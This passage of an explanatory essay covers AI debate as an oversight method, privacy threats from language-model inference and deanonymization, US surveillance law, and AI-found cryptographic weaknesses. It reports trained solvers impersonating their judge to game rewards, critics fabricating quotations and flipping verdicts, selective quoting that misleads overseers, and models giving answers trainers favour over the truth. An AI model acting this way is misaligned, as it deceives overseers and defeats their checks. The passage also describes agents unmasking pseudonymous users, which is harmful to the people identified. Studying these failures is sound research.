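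Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant was wrong half the time. The more useful comparison is with a judge who answers without help.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
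| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When an article was hidden from the judge, letting the judge read it worked better than debate for every judge, even the weakest. The simplest remedy for an AI's information advantage is therefore to give the overseer the information, if they have time to read it.

Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Unlike a missing fact, which a judge can use as soon as someone quotes it, an explanation of a fallacy helps only if the judge can follow it.

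The tasks with nothing hidden from the judge don't isolate inference perfectly. Some cover science and general knowledge, where a debater that learned more facts in training still has an information advantage over the judge.

### Newer results on reasoning gaps

The 2024 results suggested that debate does little for a judge who already has all the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows that it can help under certain conditions. In the experiments, one AI solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, whereas earlier debaters were not free to agree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

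Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a useful critic might name an input on which the program fails, which the judge can then test. Further rounds of argument added nothing.

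Debate also has to work as a training method, where the AIs have many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its accuracy had fallen from its peak. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed near it. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%.

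The critics also learned tricks. They won almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. The judge could see the solution, so a simple text search like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment would have exposed the fakes. In a similar experiment, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games* (Wells and colleagues, 2026), the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then denounce it in its last turn. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the solver's accuracy kept rising.

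### Newer results on knowledge gaps

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judged claims about COVID-19, using AIs that cited sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Only 49% of judges who were initially right stayed right after a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

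That comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If those rates held, a consultant would do better than debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. When Gemini was free to choose its answer in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. But judges were just as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer. Debate made them much better at noticing such mistakes, though it also led them to reject some correct answers. Debate may therefore suit an overseer who mainly wants to catch the AI's errors.

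In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Opus had no hidden text or other source to quote from, but it presumably knew much more about these subjects than the judges did. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while those who talked to a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

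The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that 38 of the 92 judges in the debate group were right beforehand and 53 were right afterwards. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Some of the gain may just reflect bad luck in the judges' initial answers. The final accuracy of 58% is also far below the 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations. The studies differ in many ways, but this gap is consistent with Khan and colleagues' warning about debates without verifiable evidence.

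Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

### An AI says 80% and the overseer says 40%

An AI's advantages in information and inference call for different checks. Suppose an AI puts the chance that a city's new tram line opens by 1 June at 80%, while its overseer puts it at 40%. The overseer can start by running the AI several more times on only the documents the overseer has read. If its forecasts fall to about 40%, the difference came from evidence. If they stay near 80%, it came from inference or from something the AI remembers from training.

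Suppose first that the AI had found a safety certificate on the inspector's website. The overseer can download it, confirm that it is genuine and work out how much it should matter. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which are six times as high. The certificate therefore justifies the AI's forecast if lines that open on time are six times as likely as late lines to have one by this stage. If 90% of punctual lines had one at this stage and only 15% of late lines did, the ratio is 6, and the overseer should move to 80%.

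Now suppose there is no certificate, and the overseer and the AI have the same file on 50 earlier tram lines. The overseer got the 40% from the 20 lines that opened on time. But the AI noticed that 15 of the 50 had, like the new line, finished their test runs by this stage, and that 12 of those 15 opened on time. Asking for more sources wouldn't help, but once the AI has explained its reasoning, the overseer can count the rows and confirm the 80%.

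If the AI's forecast rests on hundreds of small clues, the overseer may have to rely on its track record. Suppose the two disagree in the same way on ten similar but independent questions, and eight of the events happen. The AI's 80% makes that result much more probable than the overseer's 40% does, by a factor of

(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.4⁸ × 0.6²) = 2⁸ / 3² ≈ 28.

Ten questions are enough because the disagreement is so large. Telling 80% from 75% equally convincingly would take nearly 500.

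| Check | Mainly for | What it can establish | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources and verified quotations | Information edge | The evidence exists | The AI may show only one side |
| Search log | Information edge | What else the AI read | Often too long to read |
| Limiting the AI's access | Information edge | The AI has no documents that the overseer lacks | Gives up useful evidence, and the AI keeps what it learned in training |
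| Proof or counterexample | Inference edge | The conclusion is correct | Rarely available outside mathematics and code |
| Breaking the argument into small steps | Inference edge | Each step follows | Many judgments don't divide into checkable steps |
| Stated reasoning | Inference edge | There is a plausible argument | May not be why the AI gave its answer |
| Track record | Either | The AI is usually right on similar questions | Slow, especially for long-range forecasts |

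### Where the checks break down

An AI can mislead an overseer by quoting genuine sources selectively. Suppose the AI also found a letter from the tram line's builder that is three times as likely to exist if the line will be late than if it will be on time. The certificate alone puts the odds of the line being on time at 4 to 1, or 80%. Adding the letter lowers them to 4 to 3, or 57%. An AI that quotes only the certificate leaves the overseer at 80% without quoting anything false. Debate is a partial remedy, because an opponent with the same documents has a reason to quote the letter.

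The search log would also reveal the letter, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision is hard to scale when an agent acts faster than people can review its work. At two minutes a page, reviewing 100 pages that an agent opened would take more than three hours. If three of those pages contain something the AI left out, a spot check of ten random pages has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them. The log also can't show a decisive fact that the AI never found.

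A few checks can be worse than none. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, AIs debated questions about fictional worlds that the judge knew nothing about. The judge could check a limited number of factual claims with another AI that had the full description of the world. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the dishonest side won 1.9% of debates with no checks, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It won none with 20 checks, though that test covered only 39 debates. With a much smaller judge, the dishonest side won 18.6% of debates with no checks and 26.1% with two.

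Some of these failures happened because the AI that did the checking wrongly rejected true statements. In others, the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant and then trusted the side that had said it. The smaller judge mostly made this second mistake, drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate information. The experiment also varied the information gap and the reasoning gap separately. With no checks, both judges lacked the same information, but the smaller one was wrong about ten times as often.

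Breaking an argument into steps is promising but has limits. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for checking intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that open-ended work often lacks steps with verifiable answers. Presenting an answer as a list of steps also isn't enough by itself. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to do this without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary answers and then fell quickly.

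An AI's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones. In the experiment described earlier that removed single news articles from a forecaster's input, the written reasoning often didn't reflect an article that had changed the forecast. This is harmless for a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it. It matters more for a forecast, because the explanation includes only a few of many considerations, and the overseer can't tell whether the others support the same conclusion.

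A track record avoids these problems, but an AI's forecast for 2046 can't be scored for twenty years. The overseer has to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, and a short-range record won't include mistakes that take decades to show up.

### Knowledge that outcomes cannot check

Some of what an AI knows may never be checkable against outcomes. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, describes a model that predicts what Alice will say next. To do this well, it may need a detailed picture of her thoughts. People can check its predictions of her words, but not its answers about what she is thinking. He draws the same contrast between the balance on a financial statement and how much money someone really has.

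Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable questions also gets it right. He says he doesn't know whether long-range forecasts meet the second condition.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem using a world that has machine learning but not Newton's physics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions accurately. Its track record is a good reason to trust the next prediction, but doesn't reveal the laws of motion. Everyone already has the same observations, so there is no hidden document to ask for.

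Christiano objects to the obvious response, which is to train the model to explain itself and reward consistent, plausible explanations. He argues that two kinds of model would do well in this training. One reports what it has worked out, and the other gives whatever answer its trainers will rate most highly. A sufficiently capable model of the second kind would score at least as well as the first. It might also be easier to learn, because it needs no extra mechanism for putting its internal picture into words.

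This makes Christiano, who helped propose debate, doubtful that it can be enough by itself. The debate experiments can't settle the matter, because researchers could score the judges only on questions whose answers they already knew. Christiano calls his argument informal and possibly flawed, and suggests some ways around it. One is to understand the inside of a model well enough to tell the two kinds apart. Another is based on the idea that reporting the truth might take less computation, since a strategic model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say.

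## Personal facts collected and personal facts inferred: two threats to privacy

An AI can also use its advantages to learn things people would rather keep private. Suppose an employer wants to know whether Maria, a job applicant, is pregnant. It could buy data from the app she uses to track her periods. Or it could have a language model read her public posts, where she has stopped reviewing wine, asked whether dental X-rays can wait, and started comparing family cars. Buying the data would give the employer an information advantage, while using the model to interpret her posts would give it an inference advantage.

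Privacy law mainly governs who may collect, keep and pass on records. In the second case, nobody passed on a record of Maria's pregnancy.

### Traits inferred from Reddit posts

Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), tested how well language models can infer personal traits from what people write online. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), this was the first comprehensive study of the risk. The study used 520 Reddit profiles and eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed correctly on its first try 84.6% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". The writer never names a city, but this unusual way of turning across traffic is typical of Melbourne.

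The models saw only the comments and could not search the web, so their advantage came mostly from better inference. Some of it came from general knowledge learned in training, since a reader who had never heard of hook turns could not make the inference however long they studied the comment.

The 84.6% measures agreement with people who labelled the profiles by hand, not with the users themselves, so the test couldn't show a model inferring more than a careful human reader could. The survey concludes that language models speed up an existing risk and do not create a new one. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models did the work about 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost. This speed and low cost matter a great deal to someone whose main protection was that nobody would bother to read ten years of their comments.

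Inferring some traits may not require a large model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that simple classifiers detect statistically significant signs of gender and age in Reddit comments, while personality is harder to detect. With enough comments, however, a classifier that is right only 52% of the time can reach statistical significance. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports accuracies between 85% and 100% for GPT-4 agents that profiled Reddit users, and warns that many users reveal enough about their background and location to help someone identify them.

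### Names for pseudonymous accounts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with web access could identify people from descriptions based on what those people had written or said.

| Group | People | Correct name | Wrong name | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users of the technology forum Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
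| Scientists interviewed about their use of AI | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |

(The published counts for Hacker News add up to 337.)

The Hacker News users were easy targets. They had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and people who want to stay anonymous are presumably more careful. The researchers used the links to establish who each user was, then removed names and links from the descriptions. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agents identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of the names they gave were correct.

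The scientists are a more realistic case, because Anthropic had published their interviews with some details removed to protect them. But nobody has an official list of who they are, so Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches by hand. Li had earlier identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues report 50% more matches, but they also tried more people, so their success rate was 27%, compared with Li's 25%.

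False matches could be a bigger problem outside the experiment. Lermen and colleagues expect agents to identify fewer ordinary users, but see no reason why wrong guesses should become more common. If they are right, a larger share of the names would be wrong. On Hacker News, the agents named 67% of people correctly and 7% wrongly. If they named only 10% of a more careful group correctly and still named 7% wrongly, about four in ten names would belong to the wrong person.

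No human investigators took part, but Lermen and colleagues estimate that a dedicated investigator could need hours for what the agents did in minutes for 1 to 4 dollars per profile. They think a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so the agent's advantage over such a person is mostly its lower cost.

### How much came from reasoning

In the experiment with web access, the researchers couldn't tell how much reasoning and search each contributed, because the search systems are opaque. A second experiment removed the web and tested matching 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts in a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows the share of people each method found when the researchers made it cautious enough for 90% or 99% of its matches to be right.

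| Method | 90% of matches right | 99% of matches right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity between profiles, scored by a language model | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity, then brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Similarity, then longer reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Every method below the first row used the same profiles, so the rise from 4.4% to 45.1% comes from better inference. The older method had both cruder inference and less evidence, because it saw only a list of attributes such as employers and cities. Reasoning helped most when mistakes had to be rare. It roughly doubled the number of people found at the 90% level, where longer reasoning added nothing, and increased the number tenfold at the 99% level.

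These figures don't measure how much search contributed to the 67% in the first experiment, because the people, task and candidate pool were all different. Measuring that would require running the first experiment again without the agent's search.

### Location data for sale

Collecting private facts can be as easy as inferring them, because many are for sale. A weather or shopping app may record a phone's location and pass it to a data broker, either through software the broker supplies or through the automated auctions that decide which advertisement to show. The broker then sells the records to advertisers, investors and government agencies.

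The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but this protects people very little. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. If a phone spends every night at one address and every weekday at another, those two addresses are nearly enough to identify its owner.

Brokers also sell inferences about people. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the broker Gravy Analytics of selling traits it had inferred from people's movements, including medical decisions, political activities and religious views. Buyers then use these inferences as evidence, as they do with the satellite car counts.

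### *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* and the mosaic theory

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police normally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. For a long time, the amendment did little to protect records held by companies. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in cases about bank records (1976) and dialled phone numbers (1979), people who voluntarily give information to a business accept the risk that the business will give it to the police.

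Courts also used to consider each act of surveillance separately. If watching a car on one trip is not a search, watching it on a hundred trips isn't either. The "mosaic theory" rejects this and considers the records together, so that many harmless observations can add up to a search. A federal appeals court applied it in 2010, in *United States v. Maynard*, after police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The judges reasoned that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little, while the same visit followed some weeks later by a trip to a baby shop reveals much more. The harm they had in mind was therefore what someone could infer from the whole. (The securities doctrine of the same name has the opposite effect, since it permits such inferences.)

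In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court (2018) applied similar reasoning to phones. The FBI obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, which placed it near four robberies. The Court held that obtaining at least seven days of such records is a search, even though a phone company holds them. The government argued that the records were imprecise and that agents had to infer where Carpenter was, but the majority replied that inference doesn't stop something from being a search. This protects people when police draw inferences from protected records, but not from posts that anyone can read.

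The mosaic theory's main weakness is that nobody can say how much information makes a mosaic. *Carpenter* left open whether fewer than seven days of location data would count, and the Supreme Court settled that question for phone locations in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres. In stages, Google gave them up to two hours of movements for some of those phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google's records were accurate to about 20 metres and typically logged a phone's location 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day for Carpenter's phone.

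The government argued that two hours of location data reveals too little to count. The majority held that no period is exempt, because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private, and a time limit would lead to endless disputes. For phone locations, courts therefore no longer need to decide how much data makes a mosaic. Part of the mosaic theory remains in the majority's reasoning, however, because the majority also stressed that police could pick any two hours from a record of nearly everything.

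Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer may tail him for just as long. The majority answered that the new method works backwards in time, on anyone, with almost no effort. The same is true of much digital surveillance. Justice Alito's dissent argued that bank records, shopping histories and web searches can be just as revealing, yet the third-party doctrine still covers bank records. The Court did not explain where it now draws the line.

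### What the government can still buy

Both rulings concern police who compel a company to hand over data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that *Chatrie* leaves open whether the government, like any private buyer, may buy equally revealing data from a broker. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) reports that courts have still not ruled directly on this question.

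The case for letting police buy phone data is that they shouldn't need a warrant for something any advertiser can buy. The opposing argument is that the Court protected the phone owner's privacy, which the owner loses whether police use a warrant or buy the data. Many critics find the second argument stronger because a warrant requirement protects little if agencies can avoid it by buying the data.

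Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI acknowledged in March that it was still buying location data. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* quotes Senator Ron Wyden calling the practice "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment." Wyden thought AI made it more dangerous because software can search far more data than analysts could.

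The intelligence agencies' own advisers had raised similar concerns. A panel reporting to the Director of National Intelligence completed a study of commercially available information in January 2022, and the government published it in June 2023. The panel found that data on sale now covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as material that agencies could once get only by targeting a person, if at all. It also warned that buyers could combine datasets to identify people. It urged the agencies to catalogue what they had bought but did not recommend that they stop buying. The Verge Today notes that the government puts such data in the same legal category as public information.

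AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* describes an internal policy, amended in February 2025, that requires intelligence agencies to assess, approve, safeguard and report their purchases of sensitive data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, writes that the Director's office published its first report on these purchases in September 2026, including figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. He wants Congress to require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

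Federal law therefore generally requires the government to get a warrant before compelling a company to produce phone locations, but no federal statute or Supreme Court decision clearly requires one before buying them. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not. Members of both parties have since reintroduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require a warrant for purchases. Montana restricted purchases by its own state agencies in 2025. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation the ruling may prove to be a high point for digital privacy protection rather than a minimum.

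Regulators can also act against the seller. The Techdirt post collection *location data*, by Bode, Cushing and Masnick, reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court sided 8–1 with the Federal Communications Commission in its effort to fine AT&T and Verizon, which had sold access to customers' locations.

### Rules that reach inferences

Requiring a warrant for purchases would not protect Maria from the employer who reads her posts. She published them willingly, and none contains the fact she wanted to hide. A rule about collection has to classify data when someone collects it, but how much a post reveals depends on who reads it later and how well they reason. For example, the same film reviews might be harmless in 2015 but be enough to identify their author in 2026.

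European law has gone furthest in trying to protect personal facts that can be inferred. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives extra protection to data revealing sensitive traits such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online, including the name of each official's spouse or partner. A name isn't a sensitive trait, but a reader can often deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait count as sensitive data.

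The deduction in that case took one easy step. In 2024 the Court went further in a case about an online pharmacy, holding that orders for medicines are health data even if the customer will only probably take them. The Court set no minimum probability. This standard gets harder to apply as AI improves. If a good enough model can infer politics from film reviews, then film reviews are sensitive data, and eventually so is nearly everything people write. Regulators would then have to apply the strictest rules to ordinary conversation or ignore most breaches.

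In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating the inference instead, through a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, yet feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to show

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
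- why the inference is relevant to the decision, and
- that the data and the method are accurate and reliable.

The person concerned could challenge the result afterwards. A lender that wanted to judge applicants by their friends' posts might meet the last condition but fail the first.

No legislature has adopted this right in full, but some have adopted parts of it. California's privacy law treats inferences that a business uses to profile a consumer as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that deduce traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a person's face, but the ban doesn't cover deducing them from posts.

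### Whether collecting less is enough

Defenders of collection rules reasonably reply that every inference needs inputs. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, a model tried to match people's posts in one film forum to their posts in others. With 90% of its matches correct, it identified 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A practical example is Google, which moved users' location records from its servers to their phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. But NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps still collect locations.

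Collecting less data protects privacy better for location records than for posts. People write posts so that others will read them, and a forum where everyone withheld anything personal would be of little use. Old posts also survive in archives, and friends may reveal what someone was careful to leave out.

Inferences can also be wrong, which harms people differently. Suppose 2% of a site's million users have a certain illness, and a model classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy correctly. It flags 18,000 people who are ill and 98,000 who are not, so about 84% of those it flags are healthy. An insurer that trusts the model would turn these healthy people away, and they might have to hand over their medical records to prove they don't have the illness. A more accurate model would wrong fewer healthy people but expose more of those who are ill. Accuracy requirements therefore help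 only people who would be misclassified, and a rule against making or using the inference is needed to protect people whose secrets the model infers correctly.

Rules on inferring personal facts are hard to enforce. Buying data leaves contracts, payments and files, so regulators could pursue phone companies and intelligence agencies can count their purchases. A landlord who asks a language model about an applicant's posts and then says the flat is taken leaves almost nothing for a regulator to find. Wachter and Mittelstadt's conditions suit banks and insurers, which make thousands of similar decisions and keep records of them, but would hardly deter a stalker. Laws against discrimination avoid part of the problem because they apply to decisions, and a pattern of rejecting pregnant applicants can be visible even when the reasoning isn't. But it takes many decisions to reveal a pattern, and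 these laws don't help someone whose only injury is that a stranger knows something private about them.

AI companies can see some of this reasoning, because it runs on their computers, and they can train models to refuse. In the test with the scientists, the agents gave no name in 22 of 33 cases. But Lermen and colleagues count refusals together with cases where the agent couldn't find a name, so the effect of the safeguards is unclear. A company can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

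## Exclusive data and exclusive models: the concentration of power

Models that anyone can download are hard to police, but they stop a few companies from keeping the best AI to themselves. The power gained from better information or inference depends on how many people have it and how long others need to catch up. In one 2026 dispute, a few AI companies had models that could find weaknesses in encryption. In another that year, by contrast, the US government, which could buy personal data about nearly every American, wanted an AI company to drop a ban on using its models for mass surveillance.

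### Encryption weaknesses that few could find

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not immediately threaten the public. The US government's "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

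This was an inference edge, because the mathematics of widely used encryption is public. Other people lacked the models, and perhaps the computing power to run them for long enough. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Finding the weaknesses also gave the labs an information edge, because they could keep the weaknesses secret. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

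The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, wanted the work to stop. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the agency's request. The joint statement two days later announced restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards on the companies' models, but no pause. A later Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that Google had paused too. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

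These accounts are compatible, since a company can pause its research without announcing it. A pause seems likely, but none of the three companies has publicly confirmed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who does such work and who sees the results.

### Would a pause keep the discoveries contained?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems that people use, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

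The fact that two companies made such discoveries separately, within months of each other, supports her. But they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, and this matters a lot. Suppose two labs each find ten, working independently, and eight are the same. A standard estimate of how many such models could find is then 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12, and a third lab of equal ability would find most of the ones that the first two kept secret. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. Any particular secret would probably last longer, but a rival would have many other weaknesses to find. (Real labs use similar methods, so a large overlap would be less conclusive than this suggests.)

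Secrecy can still help even if it lasts only until people have replaced the weak encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other organisations may well take longer.

A pause in research is harder to defend than secrecy about the results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work. A pause slows rivals down if they would get most of their results by stealing American ones. If they would find most of the weaknesses themselves, it just delays the warnings that defenders need. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has already used up about two thirds of the lead in this one field, although the source was complaining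 about the pause and may have chosen an unfavourable estimate.

The right amount of disclosure also depends on who uses the flawed method. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that did not affect any systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because cryptographers were still choosing among many new methods. Publishing a flaw in a candidate method helps them reject it. If millions of people already rely on the method, publishing the flaw helps attackers until everyone has switched.

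In December the government tried a compromise, announcing that the weaknesses existed without publishing how to exploit them. Geo News reports that this led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption. The announcement also let every rival lab know that there were weaknesses to find.

### The dispute over bulk data on Americans

Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude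 in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".

The dispute over surveillance was mainly about data that the government can buy. The Spokesman-Review, relaying The New York Times, reports that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to allow the bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports that the deal failed over this point, and that such data could include people's search histories, movements, card payments and questions to chatbots.

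In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's position, arguing that powerful AI can turn the "scattered, individually innocuous data" the government buys into a full picture of anyone's life. He also argued that such mass surveillance, if legal, is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI.

The department argued that it should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. A Pentagon official denied that the demand had anything to do with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model shut down unexpectedly in the middle of one. That worry applies more naturally to weapons and planning than to reading purchased records. But the department also made the more general point that an unelected company would otherwise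 decide which lawful things the government may do.

The courts have so far disagreed. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on its products. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation.

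On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

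These cases concern whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier. Neither will settle whether the government may buy data on Americans in bulk and have an AI read it.

### How long data and models stay exclusive

Law, contracts and secrecy can keep data exclusive. A tax office has records that no company can demand, a card company can bar buyers of its payment data from passing it on, and an intelligence agency can keep its files classified.

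Rivals also can't go back and collect data about the past. A rival who starts tracking phones today can't find out where their owners were in 2020, whereas anyone with a good enough model can find a mathematical weakness that someone else has already found. However, a single leak can permanently end a dataset's exclusivity, and many records lose value with age.

Some data advantages grow with use. A search engine with more users records more clicks, which its operator can use to improve the results and so attract more users. This loop weakens as the data accumulate. If half of all users click on a certain result, 10,000 searches give an estimate of that share with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A million searches reduce the error to 0.05 points, an improvement of less than half a point. More data still help with rare searches, which even a large company receives only a few times.

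Personal records work differently, because a file on one person can't replace a file on another. The movements of ten million strangers reveal little about where Maria, the job applicant in the earlier example, goes after work. So a government that already has files on half the population gains nearly as much power over the other half by collecting their files as it gained over the first.

Models are harder to keep exclusive. Competitors hire each other's researchers and train similar systems. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. The 90-day estimate from Reuters' source covers Chinese models in general, not only downloadable ones.

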